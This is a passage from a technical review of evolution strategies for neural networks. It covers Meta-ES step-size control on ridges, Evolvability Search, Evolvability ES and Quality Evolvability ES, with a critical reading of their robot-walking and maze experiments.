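| Meta-ES, γ* = 100 | 11,700 | 8.50 | 1.90 | 0.95 |

These figures are approximations for large N. They assume that each population settles almost at once after a change of step size, so the Meta-ES formula fails for short isolation periods. It would give zero progress at γ* = 1/4. Yet a method that compares just two trial steps of the averaged mutation, one longer and one shorter, reaches a progress of 1.00 in theory. Arnold and MacLeod's simulations with 40 and 400 dimensions agreed fairly well with the theory at γ* = 4.

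#### A cheaper way to lengthen the steps

Cumulative step length adaptation, the third method in the table, adjusts σ based on the search's recent steps, rather than using competing populations to test future progress. It keeps a running sum of the steps in which older ones count less. If the steps mostly point the same way, the sum is longer than it would be for random steps, and the method increases σ. If they tend to cancel out, it decreases σ. The method reaches half of the maximum speed on the parabolic ridge.

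A Meta-ES that runs two populations uses twice as many evaluations per generation. Since its speed cannot exceed 2, it can at best match cumulative adaptation per evaluation. Parallel processors do not remove this objection, because a search with cumulative adaptation could use them to double µ and λ, which in theory would also double its progress as long as the population stayed small compared with N.

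The Meta-ES compares better with cumulative adaptation on ridges between parabolic and sharp. If the penalty is dR^1.5, the formulas give a progress of 3.45 for the Meta-ES with γ* = 4 and 1.00 for cumulative adaptation, so the Meta-ES comes out ahead even after accounting for twice the computation. In simulations, however, cumulative adaptation did better than the theory predicts. The Meta-ES also handles noisy scores better. Above a certain noise level, cumulative adaptation shrinks the steps to zero, while the Meta-ES still made significant progress, at least in 400 dimensions.

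### All or nothing on the sharp ridge

On the sharp ridge, the isolation period decides whether the search keeps moving at all. Beyer and Hellwig (2012), in *Mutation Strength Control by Meta-ES on the Sharp Ridge*, analysed the same two-population Meta-ES there. A settled population advances by σc/√(1 + d²) per generation, and its distance from the axis costs it Nσ√(1 + d²)/(2µc) in score. Both quantities are proportional to σ. The comparison between a longer and a shorter step therefore comes out the same way at every step size, and the longer step wins if

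γ > N(1 + d²)/(2µc²).

Above this threshold, the Meta-ES keeps lengthening its steps, and its progress accelerates. Below it, the steps shrink until the search stops on the axis, even though the score could rise without limit.

Beyer and Hellwig tested this with N = 1,000, d = 5 and the best three of ten offspring, for which the threshold is 3,821 generations. Over 25 isolation periods, the step size rose steadily when γ was 7,641 and shrank towards zero when γ was 1,911. At the threshold, the run departed from the predicted steady growth, which Beyer and Hellwig attribute to random fluctuations that the theory leaves out.

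Early success does not guarantee that the isolation period is long enough. When a population starts far from the axis, selection favours longer steps whatever the value of γ, because moving inwards raises the score for many generations. In a run with too short a period, the steps grew at first, then began to shrink as the population neared its settled distance.

If the search keeps a fixed share ν = µ/λ of its offspring and c is close to 1, the condition becomes

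λγ > N(1 + d²)/(2ν).

The product λγ is the number of evaluations each population uses before the comparison. In theory, a search can therefore avoid stalling either by waiting longer to compare populations or by making more offspring per generation. Beyer and Hellwig conclude that even γ = 1 could suffice with a large enough population. But with γ = 1, the condition requires µ to exceed N(1 + d²)/2, which is more than half the number of dimensions, N, whereas the derivation assumes a population much smaller than N.

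Their experiments in 30 dimensions also show that isolation time matters separately. They held µγ, the number of parents times the number of generations in isolation, at 256 and varied the split from one parent and 256 generations to 256 parents and one generation. With d = 0.9, steps lengthened equally in all settings, but small populations with long isolation reached better scores. With d = 3, large populations with short isolation tended to converge on the axis, while smaller populations with longer isolation kept making progress.

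But long isolation is not always best. *Controlling Population Size and Mutation Strength by Meta-ES under Fitness Noise* (Beyer and Hellwig, 2013) studied a Meta-ES on the sphere that could trade population size for isolation time while keeping their product fixed. In both the noise-free theory and the iterated equations with noise, the Meta-ES chose the largest permitted population and an isolation period of one generation, and it shortened its steps. Herdy proposed a third level of selection to adjust γ itself, which requires even more computation.

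### How far this applies to neural networks

The analysis applies to searches that adjust their own σ. The evolution strategy of Salimans and colleagues keeps σ fixed, so selection cannot shrink it. Choosing σ from short trial runs could still introduce the same bias, much as short trials can favour learning rates that are too greedy.

The required horizon is also proportional to the number of weights. For a network of 167,000 weights, like the Humanoid networks that Lehman and colleagues tested, the sharp-ridge formula with d = 1 and the best three of ten offspring gives a threshold of about 49,000 generations. Each population would need about 490,000 evaluations before the search could make one decision about its step size. By this theory, larger populations would reduce the number of generations but not the number of evaluations. The requirement may be much lower in practice, because the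 formula assumes that the score falls equally steeply in every direction except one, and a network may have many directions in which the score hardly changes.

Changing the shape of the mutation distribution may also work better than lengthening the horizon. The methods above mutate equally in all directions. Covariance matrix adaptation learns which directions need longer steps, and Arnold and MacLeod cite work suggesting that it could be much more effective on ridges. But it has to learn N(N + 1)/2 numbers, which is about 14 billion for a network of that size. In *Handling Sharp Ridges with Local Supremum Transformations*, Glasmachers proposes transforming the fitness function instead, to avoid premature convergence.

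A ridge is also an unusually easy test of longer-term selection, because its best step size never changes. The best step size may change many times while a network trains, so a setting that wins over one isolation period may be out of date in the next. For network design, Beyer and Schwefel describe a different use of the two levels, in which the outer level evolves the network's structure and the inner level evolves its weights. Isolation then gives each structure time to acquire good weights before the search evaluates it.

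## Selecting only for varied offspring

A Meta-ES ranks step sizes by the scores that lineages reach later. Two methods for training robots instead select candidates whose offspring behave as differently as possible from one another, without using scores. This can favour a parent whose offspring all score badly, but it can still work where the offspring need a useful skill, such as walking, to end up far apart.

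### Counting distinct behaviours

Mengistu and colleagues call their method Evolvability Search. It scores each neural network in its population as follows.

1. Make 200 mutated copies of the network and run each one through an episode.
2. Go through the behaviours of these offspring in turn, and add a behaviour to a list if it lies more than 0.01 from everything already on the list.
3. Use the length of the list as the network's score for selection.
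4. Discard the 200 offspring.

The count depends on whether behaviours differ, not on how far apart they are. Of the five invented robots in the first table, selecting on this count would pick Peak, whose offspring walk three different distances. Two-way has a much larger variance, but its offspring walk only two different distances.

The first test was a maze that is hard to solve by only moving closer to the goal. A simulated robot had 400 time steps to navigate it, using six sensors for nearby walls and four for the direction of the goal. The robot's final position was the behaviour characterisation. Mengistu and colleagues compared Evolvability Search with a fitness-only search and novelty search. The fitness-only search rewarded robots for ending close to the goal, while novelty search rewarded them for ending far from where other robots in the current and earlier generations had ended.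 Each method ran for 1,000 generations with a population of 250.

In the second test, a two-legged robot had to walk as far as possible in 15 seconds without falling. The behaviour characterisation was the robot's position, recorded once per second, and each method ran for 2,000 generations with a population of 500.

| Method | Maze runs solved, out of 50 | Episodes in a full maze run | Distance walked by the two-legged robot |
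|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness-only search | 3 | 250,000 | Shortest |
| Evolvability Search | 49 | About 50 million | Middle |
| Novelty search | 50 | 250,000 | Longest |

If we count each candidate once and leave out its test offspring, Evolvability Search and novelty search solved the maze about equally quickly. If we count every episode, Evolvability Search was significantly slower than both other methods. One full run of Evolvability Search uses as many episodes as 200 full runs of fitness-only search. When Mengistu and colleagues repeated the fitness-only search, they needed 600 runs to get 45 solutions, so 200 runs should produce about 15. Someone who only wants to solve this maze would do better to restart the fitness-only search many times or use novelty search.

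Evolvability Search produced robots with more varied offspring than the other methods in both tasks, which is unsurprising because it was the only method that selected for the count. Mengistu and colleagues also ran the other two methods for 5,000 generations and found that the counts levelled off far below those of Evolvability Search. They infer that extra computation would not close the gap. That is plausible, but in the maze 5,000 generations use only 2.5% as many episodes as Evolvability Search used.

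In the walking task, the networks could also evolve the size and frequency of their own mutations. On a ridge, such self-adaptation tends to make mutations smaller, but selection for distinct offspring could make them larger. Part of the higher count may therefore come from larger mutations rather than better networks.

A further test gives stronger evidence that the variety was useful. Mengistu and colleagues took the most evolvable robot from each maze run, made 200 offspring, and put them into a new maze more than twice as wide, without further evolution. Together, the offspring of robots from Evolvability Search visited significantly more of the new maze than those from either of the other methods. The variety therefore did not depend on the layout of the first maze, though the test did not measure whether these robots would learn to solve the new maze faster.

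### Measuring variety without extra episodes

Evolvability ES, the method of Gajewski and colleagues, brings this idea to an evolution strategy (ES) by measuring the variety of the central individual's offspring. With 10,000 offspring, it needs 10,000 episodes per generation, the same number as a standard ES of that size. The more obvious approach, scoring each offspring by the variety of its own offspring, would take two million episodes per generation if each offspring had 200 of its own.

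Let B be the behaviour of a random offspring θ + σε, such as the distance it walks, and let μ be the mean of B over all possible offspring. The first version of the method maximises the variance,

V(θ) = E[(B − μ)²] = E[B²] − μ².

E[B²] and μ are both averages over offspring, like the mean score J in a standard ES. The formula for the gradient of J therefore works for each of them:

∇E[B²] = (1/σ) · E[B²ε] and ∇μ = (1/σ) · E[Bε].

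Combining the two gives

∇V = (1/σ) · (E[B²ε] − 2μ · E[Bε]) = (1/σ) · E[(B − μ)²ε].

The last step adds the term μ² · E[ε], which is zero because the random vectors average to zero. The result is the standard ES gradient with the score replaced by the squared distance from the mean behaviour. The program can therefore run the same five steps, except that in step 3 it multiplies each random vector by (Bᵢ − B̄)², where B̄ is the average behaviour of the offspring. If the behaviour characterisation has several numbers, the program adds up the squared differences.

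Suppose there is one weight and σ = 1. Four offspring with ε = −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5 end up at 1, −1, −5 and 5 metres. A standard ES that rewards forward distance estimates a gradient of 1, and the third offspring pushes the centre away because it walked backwards. The mean position is zero, so Evolvability ES uses the squared positions 1, 1, 25 and 25 and estimates a gradient of 12. The third offspring now pulls the centre towards itself, as the fourth does, because both ended up far from the mean.

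Gajewski and colleagues rescaled the behaviours in every generation to have a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one. When behaviour is a single number, this divides the gradient by the current variance, so the search follows the proportional increase in variance. They did not convert the values to ranks, as a standard ES often does, because ranks discard the distances between behaviours.

Katona and colleagues point out that Evolvability ES lacks a standard ES's preference for robust regions. The two-million-episode version would average evolvability over all the points around the centre, and so avoid places where only one exact setting of the weights has varied offspring. Evolvability ES measures evolvability only at the centre. However, V still changes smoothly with θ, as J does.

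#### Entropy instead of variance

Variance rewards extremes. If robots can end up anywhere between −10 and 10 metres, the variance is highest, at 100, when half of them reach each end. An even spread over the whole range has a variance of only 33. The second version of Evolvability ES maximises entropy instead, which is highest for the even spread:

H(θ) = −E[log p(B)], where p(b) = E[φ(B′ − b)].

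B′ is the behaviour of a second random offspring, and φ is a bell-shaped curve that is high when the two behaviours are close. p(b) therefore measures how crowded the offspring are around behaviour b. The program estimates p(b) by comparing every offspring with every other, which takes extra arithmetic but no extra episodes.

The gradient is harder to derive because it involves the logarithm of an average inside another average. If the behaviours are spread fairly smoothly, it amounts to multiplying each random vector by about −log p(Bᵢ), so the centre moves towards offspring with rare behaviours. A behaviour in a region one tenth as crowded gets a weight about 2.3 (ln 10) higher. Gajewski and colleagues extended existing software methods to compute such gradients automatically. In *Introducing EvoGrad*, Stanley, Lehman and Clune (2019) present the resulting code library and describe entropy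 as the more principled measure of diversity, because it is highest when offspring cover all possible behaviours evenly.

### A one-dimensional example

Gajewski and colleagues first tried both versions on an artificial problem with one parameter x, whose behaviour is

f(x) = 5 sin(x/5) sin(20x).

The second sine is a fast wave that repeats about every 0.31 units. The first is a slow wave that sets the fast wave's height, 5 sin(x/5). With σ = 0.5, the mutations span several fast waves, so the offspring of any x land on peaks, troughs and everything between. The variance of a sine wave is half the square of its height, which gives

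V(x) ≈ 12.5 sin²(x/5).

Between about x = 1 and x = 7.85, the height of the fast wave grows from about 1 to its maximum of 5, and the variance V rises without a dip from about 0.5 to about 12.5. The slope of V at x = 1 is about 1, so the search moves right until it reaches 7.85. In the experiment, both versions of Evolvability ES came close to this point using 500 offspring per generation.

A standard ES that used f(x) as the task score would find almost no gradient here, because the peaks and troughs cancel out in the average. The size of the mutations also matters. With σ = 0.05, they would cover only part of one fast wave, so the variance would rise and fall with that wave, and a search that took small steps from x = 1 could stop at a local maximum. A point's evolvability therefore depends on the mutations that the search will apply to it.

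### Robots whose offspring walk in different directions

Gajewski and colleagues then applied the method to Half-Cheetah and Ant in the PyBullet simulator, using 10,000 offspring per generation, σ = 0.02 and 12 runs of each method. Each episode lasted 1,000 time steps. The simulator and the robots' actions were deterministic, so lucky episodes could not inflate the spread. Each run took about five hours, with two runs sharing 550 processor cores.

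For Half-Cheetah, the behaviour characterisation was the robot's final horizontal position. Both versions found a central individual with about half of its offspring running left and half right. For Ant, it was the robot's final position on the plane. The offspring's final positions formed a ring around the starting point, so mutations could produce a walk in nearly any direction.

The offspring also walked almost as far as those of a standard ES that rewarded only forward distance. The table shows the offspring's mean distance from the starting point, in any direction, relative to that ES.

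| Robot | Weights in the network | Variance version | Entropy version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 74,246 | 92.1% | 93.9% |
| Ant | 75,272 | 85.4% | 83.2% |

The shortfall from standard ES was statistically significant for both robots, but the two versions of Evolvability ES did not differ significantly. These percentages measure ability to walk, not fitness. If the task were to run right, the half of the Half-Cheetah offspring that run left would have negative scores, and the mean score would be near zero.

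The split between left and right is expected when maximising variance. The entropy version also produced it, which is more surprising because that version should favour an even spread. One possible reason is that Gajewski and colleagues set the width of the curve φ to one standard deviation of the rescaled behaviours, which makes the entropy estimate very blurred. An even spread has an estimated entropy of about 1.52, and a half-and-half split with the same variance has 1.49, so filling in the middle raises the estimate only slightly.

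The ring is harder to explain from the variance formula. Robots spread evenly around a circle of radius R have a total variance of R², but so do robots in two equal clusters on opposite sides of it. Selecting for variance alone doesn't favor the ring over the two clusters, so the ring probably also reflects how these networks turn mutations into movement.

Few of the Ant offspring from Evolvability ES ended up inside the ring. Standard ES left significantly more of its offspring within five units of the start, although in theory it is the method that favours robustness. Evolvability ES also selects against mutations that stop a robot from walking, because a robot that stays at the start adds nothing to the variance when the average position is there.

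#### Two species instead of one

A single network may not be able to reach every useful behaviour by mutation. Gajewski and colleagues therefore also tried using two central individuals, or species, in Ant and maximised the variety of their combined offspring. In one variant, they started the two species from separate random weights. In the other, they first trained one central individual, then split it into two and continued for 20 generations.

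The species specialised in different directions, even though the objective did not require it. But they covered the plane no better than a single central individual, although six runs may be too few to show a difference. Ant leaves little room for improvement, since the offspring of one network can already walk in nearly every direction. Gajewski and colleagues expect separate species to help more where the behaviours are less alike, such as swimming and flying.

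### How one network can contain two behaviours

Gajewski and colleagues prove by construction that small random changes to a single network can give it opposite behaviours. For any two continuous control rules, g and h, which map a robot's sensor readings to its actions, they construct a network with five hidden layers that contains one subnetwork approximating g and another approximating h. A separate part of the network acts as a switch, controlled by a single weight that starts at zero. If a mutation makes this weight positive, the switch passes on the output of g and blocks h, and if a mutation makes it negative, the reverse happens. About half of all mutations therefore produce each behaviour.

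Both subnetworks must still work after their own weights mutate, so the argument holds only if all the mutations are small enough. It does not show that such a network exists for σ = 0.02 or that a search would find it. The proof also covers only two behaviours, and Gajewski and colleagues leave open whether one network could combine a continuous range of them, as the Ant networks appear to do.

The switch also shows how a lineage can lose its variety. Suppose an offspring inherits a switch weight of +σ. Its own offspring return to the other behaviour only if their mutation is below −σ, which happens 16% of the time. At +2σ, the chance falls to 2%. The original network would get the highest possible score under Evolvability ES because the method measures variety only one generation ahead, yet many of the network's grand-offspring would behave like their parents.

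Gašperov and Đurasević (2023), in *On Evolvability and Behavior Landscapes in Neuroevolutionary Divergent Search*, propose a longer-term definition of evolvability that also counts the evolvability of the offspring. The definition applies where the researcher has divided behaviours into separate categories. They estimate evolvability with a Markov chain, which models the probabilities of moving from one category to another.

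Gašperov and Đurasević also distinguish how much offspring vary from how much they differ from their parent. Suppose a parent stays at zero and all its offspring end up between 9 and 10 metres away in the same direction. The largest distance between parent and offspring is 10 metres, but the largest between two offspring is only 1 metre. They suspect that such parents mislead novelty search as local peaks mislead fitness-only search, since their offspring look new but do not lead in many directions. Selection for varied offspring would rank this parent low.

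### Using varied offspring to start further evolution

If varied offspring help a lineage adapt, a population with many behaviours should learn a new task quickly. Gajewski and colleagues tested this on Ant. They took populations trained by Evolvability ES and continued training them with a standard ES that rewarded walking in one direction. For comparison, they ran the same standard ES from random starting weights. After 5, 10 and 20 generations, the populations from Evolvability ES walked significantly further in the chosen direction (p < 0.0005, 12 runs). The variance and entropy versions of Evolvability ES did not differ significantly.

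These populations had a large head start. If the offspring spread evenly around a ring, one in eight (1,250 out of 10,000) walks within 22.5 degrees of the chosen direction before the new training begins. The switch network also suggests why so few generations are enough. Moving its switch weight by 2σ would make 98% of the offspring behave the same way, without learning either behaviour from scratch. This would also remove most of the variety among the offspring, so a population that has adapted to one direction may adapt more slowly to the next.

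The comparison also involved unequal amounts of training. The Ant results above come from generation 100, so producing such a population takes about a million episodes. The random starting weights had no earlier training, and 20 generations of ES give them only 200,000 episodes. The experiment therefore shows that a population trained for variety adapts faster than an untrained one, but not that variety is better preparation than other training of the same length. One could test that by training a standard ES to walk in some other direction for 100 generations and then changing the direction.

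Even so, the earlier training could reduce the total training needed if there are several new tasks. To take invented figures, suppose that a standard ES needs 100 generations to learn each direction from scratch, but only 20 when it starts from a population that Evolvability ES has trained for 100. Learning one direction would then take 120 generations with the earlier training and 100 without it, while learning two would take 140 with it and 200 without. This is why the method suits someone who does not yet know which tasks will come up. Gajewski and colleagues make a related comparison with MAML, a gradient-based method for finding starting weights from which a network adapts quickly.

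### Why these results do not yet show a rescued search

Adapting quickly to a new task is different from escaping a dead end. To demonstrate an escape, an experimenter would have to take a search whose score has stopped rising, select for varied offspring for a while, and then return to selecting for fitness. The fair comparison would be a fitness-only search continued from the same point for the same number of episodes. Mengistu and colleagues suggest a similar experiment but did not run it. They would take a robot found by another method, use Evolvability Search to make its offspring more varied without losing its ability to solve the task, and then evolve it further.

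The Ant experiment did not test whether selecting for varied offspring can rescue a stalled search, because no search had stalled. The plane had no obstacles, and the standard ES learned to walk forwards sooner than Evolvability ES learned to walk in all directions. The maze experiment comes closer to such a test, because fitness-only search usually got stuck there. But Evolvability Search started with new populations instead of the stuck ones, so its 49 successes show that it can avoid getting stuck but leave open whether it can free a search that already is.

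More evolvable candidates do not necessarily lead to higher scores later, either. *On Selection for Evolvability* (2016), a University of Manchester thesis, compared fitness-only search on four test functions with an algorithm that selects on noisy estimates of evolvability. This algorithm produced greater long-term evolvability in some settings, but did not reach higher long-term fitness in any of them. A modified version, which was better at identifying the best of several options from noisy trials, improved both measures over the original. The thesis concludes that selecting on estimated evolvability may be viable for problems that change over time.

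Selection for variety alone also fails when a task requires a particular behaviour at a particular moment. Katona and colleagues found that Evolvability ES outperformed standard ES at ordinary Humanoid walking, but they expect it to score zero on average if the robot is given a new direction to walk in at the start of each episode. The robot could learn to walk, but selection for variety would not reward it for following the instruction. One remedy is to reward variety only to the extent that the varied results are good. *Meta-Learning an Evolvable Developmental Encoding* (2024) does this for small neural networks that grow a design step by step. It rewards each network by its QD-score, which adds up the quality of the best design of each kind.

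## Selecting for fitness and evolvability together

Evolvability ES ignores task scores, so it solves a task only if spreading out the offspring's behavior happens to solve it. Gajewski and colleagues suggested adding evolvability as an extra objective to a search for fitness, which would again need no extra episodes. Katona and colleagues built such a method, Quality Evolvability ES (QE-ES), which searches for a central individual whose offspring score well and behave differently from one another.

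They tested it on ordinary walking, walking in a commanded direction, and walking with a trap in the way. The trap experiment comes closest so far to testing whether selecting for evolvability can get a search past a dead end.

### Ranking offspring on two measures

QE-ES samples and runs its offspring as standard ES does. It then records each offspring's task score and the squared distance between its final position and the average final position of all the offspring.

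Adding these numbers would mean deciding how many points of score a square metre of spread is worth. Katona and colleagues avoid that decision by using nondominated sorting from NSGA-II, an algorithm for problems with several objectives. One offspring dominates another if it is at least as good on both measures and better on at least one. The program then does the following.

1. Put every offspring that no other offspring dominates into the first front.
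2. Set the first front aside, form the next front from the remaining offspring in the same way, and continue until none are left.
3. Within each front, place offspring with distant neighbours ahead of those in crowded stretches. The two ends of the front come first.
4. Turn the resulting order into evenly spaced weights, from 0.5 for the best offspring to −0.5 for the worst.
5. Use these weights in place of the scores in the standard ES update.

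Suppose four offspring end up at the positions below, and the score is the distance forwards. Their average position is the starting point.

| Offspring | Metres forwards (score) | Metres sideways | Squared distance from mean | Weight in ES | Weight in Evolvability ES | Weight in QE-ES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | 8 | 0 | 64 | 0.50 | −0.17 | 0.33 |
| Diagonal | 5 | 9 | 106 | 0.17 | 0.17 | −0.17 |
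| Back | −11 | −5 | 146 | −0.50 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| Short | −2 | −4 | 20 | −0.17 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Straight has the best score and Back has the largest distance, so nothing dominates either. Diagonal beats Straight on distance and Back on score, so it joins them in the first front. Straight dominates Short, so Short is alone in the second front. Straight and Back tie for first place because they are the ends of the first front, and Diagonal comes third. Straight and Back each get the average of the two highest weights in the table.

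Diagonal is second on both measures but gets a negative weight, mostly because there are only four offspring. If score and distance were unrelated, 10,000 offspring would form about 200 fronts of 50 on average, and crowding would only reorder offspring within a front.

Back gets a high weight for a reason that also applies in larger examples. The offspring furthest from the average is always at one end of the first front, however badly it scored. QE-ES therefore pulls the central individual towards an offspring that standard ES would push it away from.

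### The set-up

Katona and colleagues used the PyBullet versions of Ant and Humanoid. The networks had two hidden layers of 256 units, giving about 75,000 weights for Ant and 81,000 for Humanoid. Each generation had 10,000 offspring with σ = 0.02. An episode ended when the robot fell over or time ran out.

Ant runs lasted 200 generations, or two million episodes, and took 6 to 12 hours on 120 processor cores. Humanoid runs lasted 800 generations, or eight million episodes, and took one to two days. The team ran each method at least ten times on each task it was tested on. ES and QE-ES used the same number of offspring and generations, so they ran the same number of episodes, though episode length could differ depending on how long the robots stayed upright.

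The original paper gives averages and describes the differences between methods without significance tests. In the doctoral thesis *Evolution of evolvability for neuroevolution*, Katona (2023) adds the tests and withdraws some of the claims. The table shows the gap between the medians of ES and QE-ES.

| Task | Robot | Difference between medians | p | Significantly better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
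| Ordinary walking | Ant | 0.45 | 0.61 | Neither |
| Ordinary walking | Humanoid | 5.27 | 0.86 | Neither |
| Commanded direction | Ant | 4.70 | 0.0036 | QE-ES |
| Commanded direction | Humanoid | 0.31 | 0.37 | Neither |
| Trap | Ant | 25.5 | 0.0005 | QE-ES |
| Trap | Humanoid | 5.72 | 0.027 | QE-ES |

### Ordinary walking

When the task is to walk forwards, the two aims largely coincide, because offspring can only end up far apart if they can walk, and some of them will walk forwards. Katona and colleagues compared the average distance the offspring walked. This measure must count distance in any direction, since the forward distances of offspring that scatter in all directions from the start would average near zero.

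On Ant, standard ES was slightly ahead of Evolvability ES. On Humanoid, Evolvability ES walked further on average than standard ES, and QE-ES came between them. The paper took the Humanoid result as a sign that searching for evolvability alone can sometimes lead to better task performance than searching for fitness, but the thesis does not support this. The medians of ES and Evolvability ES on Humanoid differed by 10.5, but runs of the same method varied so much that p was 0.39. None of the six pairwise comparisons on ordinary walking was significant.

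On Ant, QE-ES performed much like Evolvability ES, and the geometry suggests why. Suppose the offspring end up on a circle of radius R around the start, and their average position is m metres forwards of it. An offspring that is x metres forwards then has a squared distance from the average of

R² + m² − 2mx.

Every extra metre forwards raises the score by one and lowers the squared distance by 2m. No offspring on the circle dominates any other, so they are all in the same front, and the sorting does not generally rank those that walked forwards higher. QE-ES still favours longer forward walks because they improve both measures.

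### Walking in a commanded direction

In the next task, the program picked one of eight directions at random at the start of each episode and gave it to the network as two extra inputs. The score was the distance walked in that direction, so the robot had to learn to steer as well as walk.

A robot that ignores the command scores zero on average. For example, if it always walks 20 metres east, it scores 20 when the command is east, −20 when it is west, about 14 or −14 on the diagonals, and zero for north and south. Evolvability ES should therefore score zero on average here. Katona and colleagues describe results only for ES and QE-ES.

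Standard ES and QE-ES both learned the task on Ant, and QE-ES scored significantly higher. On Humanoid, standard ES got stuck in every run, while QE-ES made some progress in a few. The Humanoid difference was far from significant, so it is weak evidence at most.

The difference probably comes from how the two methods score a robot that can walk but not yet steer. Standard ES scores such a robot no higher on average than one that stands still, so it does little to favor walking before the robot can steer. QE-ES rewards the robot for ending up far from the others, so the search can acquire the two skills one after the other.

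But this credit has little to do with evolvability. The paper doesn't mention changing the behaviour characterisation for this task, so the program presumably still used the final position. If so, the commands themselves spread the offspring out. If 10,000 identical robots all obeyed perfectly, they would finish evenly spread over eight directions and get a very large variance, even though mutation had changed nothing about them. An obedient robot that walks further also improves on both measures, so the two aims conflict less than they were meant to. The Ant result shows that the extra ranking criterion helped, but not that the method found weights with more varied offspring.

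### Walking out of a trap

The last task put a U-shaped box in front of the robot, with the open side facing it. If the robot walks straight ahead, its score rises until it reaches the back wall. To get further, it has to go around the side walls, which lowers its score along the way. This makes the task deceptive for a search that selects only for fitness. Humanoid faced a box that earlier researchers had used to test novelty-seeking versions of ES. Katona and colleagues enlarged the box from three metres to four for the wider Ant robot.

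Standard ES ended up trapped in every run with both robots. QE-ES escaped in every Ant run and in most Humanoid runs.

Suppose 99 of 100 offspring stop at the back wall, three metres ahead of the start. The last one leaves the box and finishes two metres behind the start and six metres to the side. It has the worst score, so standard ES gives it the lowest weight. Its squared distance from the average is about 60, while the others are very close to the average, so QE-ES places it at the end of the first front. The central individual moves towards parameters that produce walks out of the box. If a later offspring gets around the box and keeps walking forward, it will have both a high score and a large distance, and it will dominate all those at the wall.

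The Ant result is strong. The Humanoid result is weaker by the usual test, because Katona's thesis makes ten comparisons between methods across the three tasks, and a standard correction for that number would require p below 0.005. However, the count of escapes is also informative. Even if only six of ten Humanoid runs escaped, the smallest possible majority, while none of ten ES runs did, chance alone would produce a difference that large only about once in a hundred experiments.

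If the distance measure counts distance in any direction, as it must in ordinary walking, a robot that turns round and walks away from the open side of the box scores as well as one that gets past the box. Katona and colleagues also mapped the final positions of the offspring in single runs, and took these maps as evidence that QE-ES overcame the trap. The share of offspring that finished beyond the back wall would have been a more direct measure.

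As in the maze experiment with Evolvability Search, every run started from scratch, so it remains unknown whether switching to QE-ES would free an ES run that has already stalled at the wall. The mechanism above suggests that it would, provided that at least a few offspring of the stalled network still leave the box. A network that has trained for a long time to push against a wall may have very few such offspring, because standard ES favours weights whose offspring all do the same thing well.

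### More evolvable weights, or a bonus for exploring?

Katona and colleagues argue that QE-ES has to find more evolvable weights because it must adapt a single central individual to many behaviours, whereas a search that keeps an archive could collect unrelated candidates. A simpler explanation is that the squared distance acts as an exploration bonus. On this account, rewarding offspring for being somewhere unusual draws the search out of the box, but the weights it reaches need not be better starting points for anything else.

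Within one generation, the two accounts describe the same arithmetic, because Evolvability ES increases the variance of offspring by rewarding their distance from the average. The accounts make different predictions about what happens later. If QE-ES finds more evolvable weights, its final central individual should have more varied offspring than that of standard ES and adapt faster to a new task. If the distance is only a bonus, the variety could vanish once the robots have left the box.

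There is little evidence on this point. In the PyBullet Humanoid runs, the offspring of Evolvability ES had the most varied final positions and those of standard ES the least, with QE-ES in between. Direct selection for variety should produce this result, which does not measure adaptation. The team did not train the networks that had escaped from the trap on anything else.

Later experiments in the thesis point towards the exploration bonus, though only for ordinary walking. Katona reran the methods in another simulator, Brax, which runs thousands of episodes at once on a graphics processor. The score was the distance between start and finish. The thesis measures the variety of offspring with an entropy estimate, which is higher when their final positions are less crowded. Each figure is an average over ten runs.

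| Method | Ant, distance | Ant, entropy of offspring | Humanoid, distance | Humanoid, entropy of offspring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard ES | 57.9 | 6.6 | 7.9 | 4.7 |
| Evolvability ES | 12.6 | 6.7 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| QE-ES | 28.1 | 6.7 | 5.1 | 4.9 |

An increase of 0.1 in this entropy means the offspring are about 10% less crowded on average, and an increase of 0.2 means about 20%. Selecting for evolvability therefore increased it very little here, while policies evolved with QE-ES walked half as far as those evolved with standard ES on Ant and about two thirds as far on Humanoid.

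The loss of distance was probably smaller than it looks. These distances were measured on the central individual, whereas the PyBullet comparisons averaged over the offspring. A central individual whose offspring walk in every direction may walk poorly itself, as with a network whose switch weight sits at zero, between two behaviours. This problem doesn't affect the entropy figures, which describe the offspring. Other differences could also matter: the Brax networks had only about 10,000 to 20,000 weights, and an episode lasted 250 time steps. The score also already counted distance in any direction, so standard ES put less selection pressure on offspring to all go the same way.

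Katona suggests that the results in the thesis may have been modest because the search had only weak control over the effects of mutation. With a plain list of weights, a search can change those effects only by moving to points with good neighbours.

QE-ES, like Evolvability ES, measures variety only around the current centre. Katona tried to average evolvability over the offspring, and to limit computation by estimating every offspring's evolvability from one shared set of episodes. The set has to double with each additional weight, so a network with five weights needs 32 times as many episodes as standard ES. This makes the method impractical for networks with tens of thousands of weights.

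### What the comparison leaves out

Standard ES is a weak opponent on a task built to defeat it. Several other searches would help to explain why QE-ES succeeded.

The reported trap results compare only ES and QE-ES, so they do not show that the combination was necessary. The most obvious missing comparison is Evolvability ES, which selects for variety alone. It would probably leave the box too, since its offspring end up further apart outside. If it escaped as often as QE-ES did, the task score would have contributed little to the escape, though it might still help the robots to go forwards afterwards.

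Standard ES with larger mutations would be another useful comparison. On one of Lehman and colleagues' artificial landscapes, ES with a large σ crossed a gap to reach higher fitness. Katona and colleagues kept σ at 0.02 throughout. A larger σ might get ES out of the box, or it might make so many robots fall over that they never learn to walk.

One way to test the explanation above for the commanded-directions task is to give each robot a bonus for its distance from the start, regardless of its direction or what the other offspring do. If this bonus matched QE-ES on that task, variety among the offspring would not be the cause of the improvement. Using a fixed weighted sum of score and squared distance would show whether the nondominated sorting itself matters.

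Using the same settings for all methods makes the comparison even-handed, but the best settings for ES may not be the best for QE-ES. Katona and colleagues state that they took their settings from Gajewski and colleagues, but they list the strength of the penalty on large weights as 0.005, while the earlier paper lists it as 0.05. The penalty could affect evolvability, because a mutation of fixed size changes a network more when its weights are small. Neither paper tests how much the results depend on the penalty.

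### The choice of final position

In all three tasks, the behaviour characterisation was the robot's final position. This suits the trap unusually well, because a robot that escapes ends up in a different place from those that are stuck together. Whoever chose these two coordinates had in effect already specified what kind of variety would help the search.

Other researchers have described walking robots by the share of time that each leg touches the ground. With that description, an Ant would count as highly evolvable if its offspring hopped, crawled and trotted, even if they all ended up at the back wall. QE-ES might then learn more ways of walking, which could be valuable if a leg broke, but selecting for evolvability would not help it leave the box.

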